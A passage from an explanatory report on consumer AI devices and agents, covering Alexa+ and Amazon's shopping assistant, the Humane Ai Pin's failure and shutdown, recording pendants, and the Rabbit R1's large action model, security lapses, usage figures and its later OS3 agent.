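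Alexa+ can also use websites. In Amazon's example, the agent arranges an oven repair by finding a repairer on Thumbtack, logging in, booking the visit and reporting back. Amazon's launch post says the user doesn't need to supervise this, whereas Google leaves the final tap on a taxi booking to the user. A confirmation step matters more on a speaker because the owner can't watch the agent work.

### Reviews and use

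Reviews of Alexa+ have been poor. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, pogueman tested it with 135 tasks on an Echo Show, the model with a screen, and found that it got about half of them right. The Verge's Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, quoted in Tangermann's *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, criticized the kind of software itself, saying that "what you want when controlling your home is predictability". 9to5Mac reported that a WIRED reviewer was also unimpressed after a month.

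Alexa+ can keep listening after it answers, so people need not repeat the wake word. When a Notebookcheck reviewer set a timer while cooking and went on talking with his family, Alexa+ apparently treated something they said as an order to delete the timer. He also found simple commands slower on older devices. The old Alexa could set a timer reliably, so the upgrade could make an Echo worse for people who bought it mainly for that.

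Consumer Reports' reviewer had found the old Alexa increasingly buggy and had started moving his home's devices off it a couple of years before he tried Alexa+. According to Forkast, Consumer Reports still found Alexa+'s home controls buggy and its app slower than those of Apple, Google and Samsung.

Amazon's own figures are much more positive. In its October 2026 product announcement, the company said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two or three times as much (Amazon, 2026). People may talk more because they enjoy the conversation, but they may also be repeating requests that failed. The number of users is also hard to interpret, because "the new Alexa experiences" seems to include the shopping assistant in Amazon's store.

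### Alexa in Amazon's shop

That shopping assistant began as Rufus, a chatbot in the Amazon app and website. In May 2026 Amazon combined it with Alexa+ and renamed it Alexa for Shopping. It is free and doesn't require Prime or an Echo. Shoppers had to click an icon to use Rufus, but the new assistant's answers appear by default in the main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

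What a customer says to an Echo now influences what Amazon's shop suggests, and shopping activity influences what the Echo says. In the launch announcement, Amazon gave the example of a customer who discusses a school science project with the speaker and asks the shopping app for supplies the next day. The assistant can fill a basket on a schedule and leave the customer to check out. It can also buy a product automatically once the price falls to a level the customer has set. Its Buy for Me feature places orders with some other retailers, using the customer's saved address and card.

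Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts at the end of October that more than 400 million customers had used the assistant in 12 months and that US users spent 50% more per order than other customers (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Rufus alone had already served over 300 million customers in 2025, so much of the total comes from people who were already shopping on Amazon. People making a large or expensive purchase also have more reason to ask for advice, which would raise the average order among users even if the assistant persuaded nobody to spend more.

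Jassy told the analysts that he expected Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent people use to buy from Amazon. About a month earlier, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse agent from its site. Jassy said that few customers shopped through outside agents because doing so was no more convenient than going straight to a retailer. He has an interest in that view, since Amazon sells advertising to companies that want shoppers to see their products.

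Amazon has since extended the assistant to Canada (Blake, 2026, *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*). In the United States, it is inviting some customers to shop by text message (Tate, 2026, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*). Neither service requires a speaker. Amazon still wants to sell hardware, and in October it released tablets, starting at $229, that have Alexa+ built in and also run apps from Google's store (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*).

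### Price, habit and usefulness

The Echo's low price helped put it in millions of homes, at a heavy cost to Amazon. The latest Echo Dot costs $99.99, twice the 2016 price, although it now includes a smart home hub and a Wi-Fi extender. Most people who have the full version of Alexa+ probably get it through Prime, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many would pay $19.99 a month for an agent.

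People also formed a habit of using voice assistants, and seven requests a day is more than most apps can expect. But they used the assistants for particular jobs, and asking for the weather every morning did not lead them to order taxis or groceries by voice. A company with a product people use every day can add an agent to it, as Amazon has done with its search bar, but people may keep using it for the same jobs as before.

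How useful a speaker is depends on the task and on what else is within reach. A speaker is better than a phone for setting a timer with wet hands but worse for choosing a coat. Amazon seems to accept this, since it has put its whole store on the larger Echo Shows, where customers can look at products while they talk. Amazon says that Alexa+ users complete purchases on Echo Shows at three times the rate they did with the original Alexa. It does not give the original rate, but if that was near the 2% of 2018, most owners still buy nothing this way.

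Alexa+ is close to a test of whether weak models held these devices back, because many owners got a much better model on the same speaker at no extra cost. So far Amazon has published figures for conversation and for purchases in its own store, but not for how many restaurant tables, rides and repairs people book through Alexa+, or how many people book again.

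## The Humane Ai Pin and the AI pendants

Humane, like Amazon, expected to improve its device after people had bought it, but it had far less time. It released the Ai Pin in April 2024, and in February 2025 it switched off the servers the device ran on. Two start-ups, Bee and Limitless, made simpler devices that recorded the wearer's conversations. Amazon bought Bee, and Meta bought Limitless.

Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, both former Apple employees, founded Humane in 2018. Nolan (2025), in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*, reports that they raised $230 million from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Lazzaro (2025), in *The downfall of AI startup Humane*, puts the total above $240 million. Humane first presented the Pin as a possible replacement for the smartphone but had softened that claim by the time the device went on sale.

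### How a request travelled

The Pin was a square of aluminium weighing about 55 grams. It had a camera, microphones, a speaker, a touchpad and a small laser projector, but no screen. A magnetic battery on the inside of the wearer's clothing held it in place and kept it charged. It cost $699 plus a compulsory $24 a month, or $987 in the first year. The monthly fee covered online storage, use of the AI models and a new phone number on T-Mobile's network.

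Pierce, in *Humane AI Pin review*, and Wong, in *Humane’s Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*, each wore one for more than a week. A typical request went through four steps:

1. The wearer pressed and held the touchpad and spoke. The Pin did not listen for a wake word.
2. The Pin sent the request to Humane's servers over the mobile network or Wi-Fi.
3. Humane's software, CosmOS, used AI models from OpenAI and Google as well as open-source ones. For some requests it also called on an outside service, such as Tidal for music.
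4. The Pin read the answer aloud. If the wearer raised a hand in front of it, the Pin projected the text onto the palm instead.

If the wearer asked about something nearby, the Pin also took a photograph. Pierce stood outside restaurants and asked whether they had good reviews. When this worked, the Pin's software identified the restaurant using image recognition models, searched the web, and summarised what it found. He thought a phone would have taken much longer.

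The projector showed green text that almost disappeared in bright light. The wearer moved through menus by tilting the hand or moving it nearer or further away, and pinched finger and thumb to select an item. Pierce never selected the right icon on his first try, and Wong needed about five days to get good at it. Humane intended people to use the projector only briefly, for instance when a spoken answer would be awkward.

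The Pin's separate phone number let it work without a phone nearby, but calls to the owner's usual number still went to the phone, and texts from the Pin came from a number that friends did not recognise. The Pin also couldn't use Apple's iMessage. Humane had avoided asking Apple or Google for access, and so gave up much of the information their phones held about the owner.

### Slow answers, wrong answers and heat

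Nearly every request depended on Humane's servers, so a weak signal or a fault at any step could delay or lose it. Wong waited up to six seconds for a weather report that Alexa or Siri would have given almost immediately. Pierce once waited ten seconds for the Pin to save a note, only to hear that it couldn't. He estimated that three or four requests failed for each one that succeeded, and at least half the time he got no answer.

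Some of the answers Wong did get were wrong. The Pin mistook the Brooklyn Bridge for the Triborough Bridge. In his living room at 1:29 a.m., with the blinds down, it described trees outside the window. When he asked how that was possible, it added buildings and a blue sky. The AI model clearly made this error, since nothing in the photograph could have suggested a blue sky.

Other failures are harder to attribute to a single cause. Pierce asked several times for a Beyoncé song and heard an error message that included the instruction "Create a new PlayMusic action". Humane apparently meant that text for the model, which should have tried again instead of reading it out. A better model might have tried again, but Humane's software had also failed to find a well-known song and let an internal message reach the customer. Bongiorno blamed various faults on invented answers from the models, server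 problems, bugs at Humane or Tidal, and poor signals, but did not say how much each contributed.

Wong's first three days were as bad as Pierce's, but a factory reset fixed many of his problems, and calls and dictated messages then worked well for him. In Pierce's testing, about half of his outgoing calls never connected. Some of Pierce's trouble may therefore have come from faults that Humane could have fixed.

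A better model would not have solved the Pin's problems with heat and battery life. Wong's Pin overheated at least a dozen times in just over a week, and he had to wait a few minutes each time to use it again. Pierce's overheated after a couple of minutes of continuous use. Bongiorno said software updates could change how the Pin managed heat, but Wong doubted they would help much. The Pin lasted four to five hours on its internal battery, or eight to nine with the magnetic one. Humane supplied two magnetic batteries so that owners could swap them during the day. Pierce left a fully charged Pin and battery untouched in his backpack, and both were dead within five hours. TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*, however, lists "decent battery life" among the good points.

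At launch, the Pin also lacked basic functions such as setting a timer or an alarm, reading a calendar and giving directions. Humane planned to add timers and calendar access that summer. The Echo had been setting timers for nearly a decade without a large language model.

### Returns, a fire warning and the sale to HP

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year. In August 2024 The Verge published figures from internal documents showing that it had sold about 10,000, and that between May and August customers returned more Pins than they bought. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins* reports that customers had returned 3,000, leaving about 7,000 with customers. Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* reports more than $9 million in sales, more than $1 million in returns, and another 1,000 orders cancelled before shipping. At $699 each,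 $1 million is only about 1,400 Pins, so the 3,000 probably includes the cancelled orders.

The size of a safety recall supports the overall sales figure. In June 2024 Humane warned owners not to use the Pin's charging case because battery cells from one supplier might catch fire. It offered two free months of service but no replacement case at that point, according to BGR's *Is The Humane Ai Pin About To Be Hit With A Recall?*. The US product safety regulator, the CPSC, announced a formal recall on October 31. Its notice, *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), covers about 10,500 cases, and the original $699 package included one case with each Pin.

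That October Humane also cut the price to $499 for a version without the original accessories. The $24 monthly fee stayed.

The founders had started looking for a buyer by May, within weeks of the launch. Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead* reports that they hoped for between $750 million and $1 billion. Tom's Guide editor Jason England suspected that companies such as Humane and Rabbit had built their devices mainly to attract a buyer like Apple or Google. The timing fits his theory, but poor reviews and monthly server bills would also have given Humane reason to sell. By December, Humane was promoting CosmOS as software for other companies' phones, speakers and cars.

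On February 18, 2025, HP announced that it was buying assets from Humane for $116 million, about half of what investors had put into the company. HP got CosmOS, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and most of the staff, including both founders, but not the Pin business. Tuan Tran, the HP executive in charge of AI, told Bloomberg that there would be "a time and place for pure AI devices". In the meantime, HP would put AI into the computers and printers it already sold.

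### What the shutdown did to owners

Humane gave owners ten days' notice. TechSpot (2025) and the company's own announcement, which Gruber (2025) quotes, set out the terms:

- At noon Pacific time on February 28, Pins would stop connecting to Humane's servers, which ended calls, texts and AI answers.
- Humane would permanently delete all customer data at the same moment, so owners had to download their photographs, videos and notes before then.
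- Only customers whose Pins had shipped on or after November 15, 2024 could have a refund, and they had to claim it by February 27.
- Subscribers would get back the unused part of their monthly fee.

Most owners lost the full purchase price. MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025) reports that Humane advised them to recycle the device. According to a question-and-answer page that Willison (2025) quotes, "offline features like battery level" would still work. Almost nothing else would, because the assistant had never run on the Pin itself.

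The closure also cut short the safety recall. Humane had promised a partial refund to anyone still waiting for a new charging case. In June 2025 the regulator changed its notice to say that no remedy was available because Humane was no longer in business, and told owners to destroy the recalled case and throw it away.

Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) argued that HP should refund all Pin customers. It estimated that even if customers still had 8,000 Pins, refunds would cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of what HP paid for the assets. The obstacle was that HP bought Humane's assets rather than the whole company. A company that buys another whole normally takes on its obligations, but one that buys only assets may not. US law can still hold an asset buyer responsible, for instance if it continues the same product line or the deal is effectively a merger.

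Consumer Reports thought the second exception might apply. HP had bought the Pin's operating system and hired Humane's leaders, it knew about the customers, and almost nothing remained of Humane afterwards. The case under the first exception was weaker because HP ended the product line. Consumer Reports wanted the law to make acquiring companies more clearly responsible for connected devices, as it often already does for environmental clean-up and faulty products.

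It also pointed to the Pin's one-year warranty. Someone who had bought a Pin in the previous 12 months could reasonably have expected the warranty to cover features that stopped working when the servers shut down. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had warned in November 2024 that a manufacturer may be deceiving buyers if it advertises features and then fails to provide the software updates those features need. The nearest precedent dates from 2016, when Nest shut down the servers behind a $300 smart home hub. The Commission took no formal action, partly because Nest refunded customers.

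A duty to refund customers would lead buyers to offer less for failing hardware companies. Some might decide not to buy, leaving customers to claim against a bankrupt start-up. In this case, though, $5.6 million seems too small to have stopped the sale.

The shutdown also shows how much control the maker of a device like this can have over it, since Humane could stop every Pin at once. That power would be useful if an agent were doing harm, but owners had no say over it. Google could withdraw Gemini's ability to book taxis just as suddenly, but customers would still have a working phone.

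### Friend, Limitless and Bee

The makers of Friend, Limitless and Bee attempted less than Humane. Their devices contained a microphone and connected by Bluetooth to an app on the wearer's phone, so they needed no second phone number and avoided most of the Ai Pin's heat. They mainly listened and kept records, and did little of an agent's work.

Friend is a pendant that listens all the time and comments on the wearer's life through text messages in its app. Avi Schiffmann announced it in July 2024 at $99 and began shipping it the next year at $129. He sold it as a companion and didn't promise that it would make anyone more productive. Schiffmann had spent $1.8 million on the web address friend.com, and in September 2025 the company spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway. People defaced many of the posters with complaints about surveillance and loneliness. That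 autumn, Schiffmann said Friend had sold about 3,000 pendants, which at $129 each would have brought in less than $400,000.

Limitless began as Rewind, a program that recorded what people saw and heard on their Mac computers. In April 2024 its co-founder Dan Siroker announced a $99 pendant that recorded conversations during the day and produced searchable transcripts and summaries. Limitless also planned a mode that would leave out a stranger's voice until that person agreed aloud. California and several other US states generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording.

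Bee, a $49.99 wristband with a $19 monthly subscription, did much the same job as the Limitless pendant. It transcribed what it heard unless the wearer muted it, then produced summaries, reminders and to-do lists. The company said it did not keep the audio. When a reviewer for The Verge tried it, the software confused her conversations with television programmes and other recordings.

Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December. Neither buyer disclosed a price, so it is hard to judge from the deals how well the gadgets had sold. Meta stopped selling the Limitless pendant but promised existing customers at least another year of service and dropped their subscription fees. Limitless withdrew from the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other countries, and gave customers there two weeks to export their data. Amazon was still selling Bee's wristband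 in early 2026. Most of these customers did better than Humane's because the buyer kept the service running, at least for a time.

Amazon and Meta may be interested in pendants because neither owns a major phone operating system, so both depend on Apple and Google for access to a phone's microphone. An iPhone displays an orange dot while an app is using the microphone, and the owner can withdraw permission at any time. A pendant's maker decides what signal the device gives and what it sends to the company's servers. Fadell explained OpenAI's hardware plans in much the same way, and he had already applied that explanation to pins and pendants in January 2026, according to iClarified.

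### Did the devices meet a need?

In his October 2026 talk at MIT, Fadell said the early devices failed to meet a real need partly because of their founders, since people who say everyone needs an assistant tend to have one already, RFID世界网 reports. He thought technology enthusiasts found the devices interesting, while everyone else found them clever but irrelevant to their lives. He could name only Apple as a company that might earn the trust an assistant needs, though he allowed for perhaps one other, according to 新浪网's *iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026).

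Logitech's chief executive, Hanneke Faber, has made a similar complaint about AI gadgets, TechRadar reports. Fadell and Faber both have commercial reasons to prefer existing products, since he became known for his work at Apple and her company sells computer accessories.

Humane's founders said they were early. When Pierce described the Pin's faults to them, they replied that its release was "not the first chapter, but the first page". They called it a "V1", and Bongiorno told Wong that the lowercase "i" in "Ai" stood for the early days of the technology. Wong was sympathetic, pointing out that the first iPhone had no App Store and couldn't copy and paste, and that the Apple Watch became good only in its third generation. Siroker made a related argument when he sold Limitless, writing that a once fringe idea now looked inevitable.

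Wong's comparison with Apple has a weakness. Buyers of the first iPhone immediately got a good phone and web browser, whereas Pierce could rely on the Pin only to tell the time. Apple could also pay for a third version of a product that began slowly. Lazzaro argues that Humane released the Pin unfinished because ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had turned an unhurried research project into a race, and because AI products cost so much to develop and run. On this account, the founders were short of time and money as well as early.

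Weak models explain part of the Pin's failure, including the invented trees and some of the failed requests. But the Pin used models from OpenAI and Google when about 200 million people a week were using ChatGPT. People tolerated those models' mistakes in a free app but were much less willing to pay $987 for them in a device that overheated and couldn't set a timer.

Withheld access explains less here. It accounts for the lack of iMessage, and Humane would have needed agreements with other music services to offer more than Tidal. But Humane could have added a timer without anyone's permission, and it chose to build a device that did not connect to its owner's phone. As Fadell told Edwards, more context helps an AI give better and faster answers, but a pendant that collects context can solve a problem for its maker without solving one for its wearer.

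The explanation that the Pin offered nothing beyond a phone fits most of the evidence, but Pierce's review is a partial exception. After two weeks with the Pin, he wanted what Humane was selling more than he had expected, because so much of what he did on his phone took a single step, such as telling his wife he would be home in half an hour. That need is real but modest, and a watch or a pair of earbuds could also meet it, using the owner's existing phone number.

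The market for recording gadgets also suggests that Fadell's verdict is too broad. Plaud, which sells small recorders that transcribe and summarise meetings, said in 2025 that it had more than a million users. Its customers know what they want from it, and many have an employer who benefits. Friend offered companionship to anyone who might want it, and sold about 3,000 devices. *Nothing's First AI Gadget Needs to Break the Mold* (Pero, 2026) reports that a surprising number of AI gadgets are now just Bluetooth microphones for talking to AI, and that the phone maker Nothing may release one of its own as soon as December 2026.

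Humane's customers can't find out whether the Pin's only problem was that it came out too early. Much better models were available by late 2026, but the company had switched off their devices almost two years before.

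## The Rabbit R1

Rabbit unveiled the R1 at the CES trade show in January 2024 and began shipping it that spring. It cost $199 with no monthly fee, less than Humane charged for the Ai Pin. Rabbit promised that owners could ask for a taxi or a meal and its software would order it through their Uber or DoorDash accounts. The Ai Pin mostly answered questions, so the R1 is the better early test of whether a new device could bring people an agent.

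The R1 is an orange square about three inches across, with a small touchscreen, a scroll wheel, a swivelling camera and a button that the owner holds down to speak. According to TechRadar's *Rabbit denies that the Rabbit R1 is fundamentally just an Android app*, Rabbit argued that phones constrained AI apps and that it needed new hardware to rethink how people use them.

### The large action model

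Rabbit said the R1 would use a "large action model", or LAM. Its website called this a "foundation model that understands human intentions on computers" (a foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes). Language models learn from text, but Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, said in TechCrunch's *Rabbit’s Jesse Lyu on the nature of startups* that the company trained the LAM on recordings of people using apps. The software would identify the buttons they pressed and work out how to automate the task.

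Rabbit's method was attractive because other companies would not have to do anything to support it. Alexa could order an Uber only because Uber had published a skill for it, whereas Rabbit needed only a website that a customer could use. Some people doubted the claim from the start. In *rabbit’s r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)*, written after the CES presentation, an analyst at the research firm Forrester was not sure what a large action model was.

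The R1 went on sale with four connected services, Fortune (2024) reported: Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney.

### Ordering a ride

After the launch Rabbit published an account of how its system worked. Together with outside analysis of the R1's software, it suggests that a ride went roughly like this:

1. Before the first ride, the owner went to Rabbit's web portal, the Rabbit Hole, and clicked "Connect Account". Rabbit started a container, which is an isolated, temporary computing environment on a server, and the owner logged in to Uber's own website inside it.
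2. Rabbit copied the session cookie, the piece of data by which a website recognises someone who has already logged in, and shut the container down. Piiano, a data security company, kept the cookie in a vault. Rabbit's database held only a random string that stood in for it.
3. When the owner held the button and asked for a ride, the R1 passed the request to Rabbit's servers.
4. Rabbit opened Uber's web app in another container, using the saved cookie, so that Uber's site would treat the browser as the customer's.
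5. The LAM sent commands to the browser through Playwright, a tool that developers use to test websites automatically. The commands filled in the pick-up point and destination and requested the car.
6. The R1 reported the result.

This is screen automation run on Rabbit's servers instead of the owner's phone. Uber did not have to agree to it in advance, but could have stopped it at several points. A website can require a test at login that only people are supposed to pass. David Pierce wrote in his review for The Verge that he never got past such a test at the Midjourney login. In TechRadar's *Rabbit R1 AI companion*, the reviewer could not sign in to DoorDash and found that Spotify refused requests from outside software unless the customer had a paid account.

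Once the owner had logged in, a service could cancel the cookie or block visits from Rabbit's servers. Those visits may have been easy to spot, since Rabbit ran about 2,000 containers or small groups of them in a single cluster. A service could also break the automation by accident. If Uber moved the destination box, commands written for the old page might fail or enter the address in the wrong place. When Gizmodo's reviewer tried to get a ride, the R1 chose the wrong pick-up point and destination on the first try but succeeded on the second. A changed page, misheard speech or a poor location reading could have caused the errors.

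### Risks of the stored login

Many services let customers connect outside software through a standard called OAuth. The service gives the software limited permission, for instance to read a playlist, and can withdraw it later. Rabbit praised the standard but argued that authorisation for agents had not yet matured. OAuth works only if the service chooses to offer it, so the service can refuse agents access.

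A session cookie works without that cooperation, but it usually lacks those limits, so whoever holds it can do most of what the customer can do until it expires. As with Gemini, Uber might have been unable to tell a ride ordered this way from one the customer had ordered, which would matter in a dispute over a wrong address. The owner also had to type a password into a browser on Rabbit's servers. Pierce found the process "icky and insecure", though he logged in for the review.

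Rabbit gave each user separate containers, kept them apart from its main systems and never reused one after a login, so software that an intruder installed in one to record keystrokes would not capture the next customer's password. Because of the vault, a thief who copied Rabbit's database would get only random strings. These measures protected customers from outsiders, but customers still had to trust Rabbit with access to their accounts.

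### What outside developers found

Within days of the launch, the news site Android Authority installed the R1's main app on an ordinary Android phone. Lyu replied that "rabbit r1 is not an Android app". He said the operating system and the LAM ran in the cloud and worked with a heavily modified version of Android on the device, so a copied app could not access the service. TechRadar agreed that a phone could not run the cloud software, but said the part that ran on the R1 was effectively an Android app, which supported critics who thought Rabbit could have sold the whole product as an app.

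Emerge Tools, a company that analyses mobile apps, then examined what was said to be the same file. It was a launcher, the app that draws an Android device's main screen, and animations made up nearly 40% of its size. Emerge Tools' *Rabbit R1* (2024) lists components for handling Uber, Spotify, food delivery and Midjourney requests, probably by passing them to Rabbit's servers. The file contained no AI model, but Emerge pointed out that this did not show whether Rabbit ran a LAM on its servers.

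Three developers looked at the servers next. Android Authority's *The Rabbit R1 might be (somehow) sketchier than first thought* (2024) reports that one of them, known as xyz3va, said Rabbit was not using AI to work out how to operate the apps. She said the software followed a "hardcoded list of locations" to click. The developers also got Doom and Minecraft running on the servers.

Rabbit's account of its system is a fairly good answer to the part about the games. The company said it expected any registered user to be able to take full control of a container, so it had put very little code there. It said the LAM ran elsewhere and sent commands to the container. If so, running Doom in a container did not mean that someone had broken into Rabbit's main systems, and the absence of an AI model in the container proved little.

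Rabbit does not mention the list of locations in its account, though, and one passage makes the accusation more plausible. The company wrote that a state machine, a fixed set of steps in which each screen leads to a known next one, could drive most of what consumer apps do. It described such systems as rigid but efficient, and neural ones as flexible, slow and unstable. The developers and Rabbit may have been describing much the same thing, since a script for Uber's site that a program produced from recordings would be very like a list of places to click. But Rabbit had advertised a model that understood what people wanted to do on a computer, and scripts for four websites fall well short of that.

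### The access keys

The worst security failure exposed Rabbit's own access keys rather than customers' logins. A group called Rabbitude, which had been taking the R1's software apart to see how it worked, got into Rabbit's source code on May 16, 2024, and found the keys written directly into it. An access key works like a password between companies, and these identified Rabbit to four suppliers: ElevenLabs for the R1's voice, Microsoft's Azure for an older speech recognition system, Yelp for reviews and Google Maps.

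The ElevenLabs key gave full control of Rabbit's account with that company. According to Rabbitude's *rabbit data breach*, anyone with the key could read every reply any R1 had ever given, including those containing personal information, and could alter the replies. Deleting the voices would crash Rabbit's servers and disable every R1. Rabbitude published its findings in June, more than a month after gaining access, and said that Rabbit knew about the problem and that the keys still worked. To prove it had access, the group sent emails to 404 Media from Rabbit's internal admin addresses.

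Rabbit blamed an employee, whom it had since dismissed, for leaking the keys to a "hacktivist" group. It cancelled the keys and moved its remaining secrets into proper storage, but denied that its security systems had been breached. 404 Media rejected this denial because insider leaks are a common way for outsiders to get into a company. In 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'*, Emily, a member of Rabbitude, said the source of the leak was a distraction because the keys should never have been in the code.

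Emily agreed that the group had not taken customer data. Rabbit said its logs showed no misuse except the emails. It also said it had already been moving its keys to safer storage, starting with those that gave access to customers' personal information. That is hard to reconcile with Rabbitude's account of the ElevenLabs key, unless Rabbit did not consider the R1's spoken answers personal.

Rabbit then hired Obscurity Labs, a security company, to test its systems. The testers found no route from a customer's container to the stored session cookies. They didn't test the vault, because it belonged to another company and Rabbit could not authorise testing it. The test also took place after Rabbit had replaced the keys, so it can't show how safe customers were in May. Nobody has shown that the stored logins leaked, but the R1's replies, and possibly what customers said to it, had much weaker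 protection.

### Sales against use

Rabbit had sold about 100,000 R1s by September 2024, roughly ten times the number of Pins Humane sold. At $199 each, those sales came to about $20 million. That month Lyu told Fast Company that about 5,000 people were using the device. 9to5Mac reported this as 5,000 daily users, while Davis, in *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time*, reported it as the number using the device at any moment.

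The second reading is hard to believe if "using" means talking to the R1. If 5,000 people were using the device at any moment, the average buyer would be spending more than an hour a day on a gadget made for requests that take seconds. Either the figure was daily, which would mean that about 95% of buyers did not use their R1 on a typical day, or it counted devices that were merely switched on.

Rabbit's own count of completed tasks was also low. In its account of the system, the company mentions just over 40,000 LAM requests from tens of thousands of customers, or about two each at most. That was only weeks after the launch, when many people would have been trying out the main feature.

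The reviews help explain this. Gizmodo's reviewer called Spotify on the R1 a complete mess and needed a day of troubleshooting with Rabbit's staff to get Midjourney working. Pierce noted that the Midjourney connection did little more than type a prompt and press enter, since the R1 didn't display or send the finished images. Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review* said the Uber and DoorDash functions worked badly or not at all.

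Lyu told Lazzaro (2024) that teenagers were the main force behind the R1. He also described older people who found one button easier than a phone's apps, doctors who used it to translate for patients, and lorry drivers who couldn't handle a phone while driving. Most of these uses depend on voice and translation, not on ordering things. He gave no numbers to support his examples.

### Teach mode

Rabbit spent the rest of 2024 trying to support more than the four services. Its first attempt, LAM Playground, was a web agent meant to work on any site. Rabbit explained that such an agent has to break a request into steps, then connect each step to something on the page, for example by finding the search box and typing in it. Researchers call the first part planning and the second grounding. For grounding, Playground used both a screenshot and the page's source code, and it built on WebVoyager,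 an agent from academic research.

Rabbit admitted that planning was hard. People remember how familiar websites work, but a language model usually processes each site as if for the first time and can reach a dead end. A Tom's Guide reviewer wrote in *I just tested Rabbit R1's next generation LAM* that the agent was closer to what Rabbit had originally promised but did not always follow through.

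Teach mode, released in November 2024, let owners plan a task themselves by describing it one step at a time on a computer, then copying the lesson to the R1. One early tester taught it to draft a tweet by telling it to click the icon that opens the writing box, click inside the box, and type the text. Lazzaro thought it might look like the most tedious way to do something. Before the release, twenty testers had worked with Rabbit's engineers to create more than 400 lessons, but Rabbit still labelled the feature experimental.

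Lyu did not expect most owners to teach anything. Forrester had predicted in January that teaching would be too complicated for most people, since few had ever used the shortcut tools that phone makers already offered. Lyu wanted a store where people could buy lessons from others, "the app store for iOS, but for agents", but he had not set an opening date or decided how anyone would earn money from it. The store would have given Rabbit some of the power over agents that Apple has over iPhone apps.

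### Rabbit in late 2026

Rabbit survived, and in September 2026 it released OS3, an agent that works on computers people already own. Lyu said the company had shipped more than 100,000 R1s, that fewer than 5% were returned, and that its hardware gross margin was 45% to 50%, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). If the total was already about 100,000 in 2024, Rabbit has probably sold few R1s since.

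The margin also leaves out the cost of the AI models, servers and updates that owners got without a subscription. Rabbit had to pay for these out of its profit on the devices, which the margin implies was about $10 million. The company ran into financial trouble in 2025 after regulations blocked a planned launch in India, and some employees went on strike, saying it had not paid them for months. Lyu said it had since raised more money and was stable. Rabbit has 15 employees and has raised about $60 million in total.

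Rabbit has stopped making the R1 and has no plans for a successor, but was still selling the remaining stock for $199 that month. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, looked at the sales page and said he didn't really get it, though he could imagine the device being fun to play with (Downes, 2026). Rabbit's next hardware will be a small computer for people who write software by instructing an AI.

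OS3 runs mostly in Rabbit's cloud, but it acts through a program that the user installs on up to five computers. The user types a goal in a chat, and OS3 chooses a computer and works with its programs, files and web pages, or writes code to do the job. People can reach it through a browser, Telegram, iMessage, text messages or an R1. Rabbit once needed new hardware to avoid relying on the phone, but it now reaches customers mainly through other companies' messaging apps and computers.

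An agent on the user's own computer can work in a browser where the user has already logged in, so it probably has less need for cookies in Rabbit's vault. Users also supply their own access keys for AI models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or run a model themselves, so Rabbit no longer pays for every question.

But with OS3, the user gives Rabbit's agent control of a whole computer, whereas the R1's software could use only the accounts its owner had connected. In *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop*, Pogorelec (2026) examined the risks. Rabbit says it keeps no copy of the files OS3 works on, but their contents still pass through its servers to the model's supplier, so if OS3 summarises a contract, two companies receive the text. OS3 asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, but Rabbit has not listed which actions count as sensitive. It also installs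 new skills from any web address the user pastes into the chat, and Pogorelec pointed out that this removes the step at which users might read what they are adding.

### Wrong or early

Lyu told Wired that Rabbit "didn't make the wrong bet" on the engineering and that its main problem was having far less money and staff than its rivals. He has a good case on the engineering. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Hong Kong gave a model a terminal, where it could type commands to a computer, and let it explore websites by writing Playwright code. With about 1,000 lines of supporting software, the system achieved state-of-the-art results on two tests of web agents, Odysseys and Online-Mind2Web.

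Webwright uses the same browser tool that Rabbit used in 2024 and also produces a reusable program, which makes the "hardcoded list" look less damning in hindsight. A fixed script is fast and predictable, but in 2024 someone had to repair or replace it whenever a page changed. A model that can write a new script for an unfamiliar site removes most of that work.

The device is harder to defend. Gizmodo's reviewer got DoorDash to work on the R1 but said it was the last device she would use to order food, because choosing a meal means looking through many options and her phone had a six-inch screen. Forrester had objected months earlier that people tire of charging and carrying another gadget, and that a company like Uber could add voice requests to its own app. It also expected phones to take over the R1's functions, as Gemini has begun to do with rides.

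Like Alexa+, the R1 is a partial test of whether better software can make the same hardware succeed. By September 2026, Rabbit had sent out about 50 updates and connected the device to outside agents such as OpenClaw, but it has published no newer figure for active users and has stopped making the device. This is evidence that the updates did not make the R1 good enough, but it is not conclusive, because bad early reviews and a shortage of money could have ended production even if they had.

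Even with better models, people may still not trust an agent with their accounts. Meta has thousands of times Rabbit's resources, yet security experts have found serious flaws in its new Muse agent, according to 新浪网's report on Fadell's talk.

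## Siri, Gemini and Copilot in phones and PCs

The R1 had to reuse its owner's login to order a ride, because Rabbit had no agreement with Uber. The company behind a phone or PC operating system can give a built-in assistant much more access by assigning it a button and letting it read the screen and act in other apps. Apple does this to some extent for Siri, Google for Gemini on Android, and Microsoft for Copilot in Windows.

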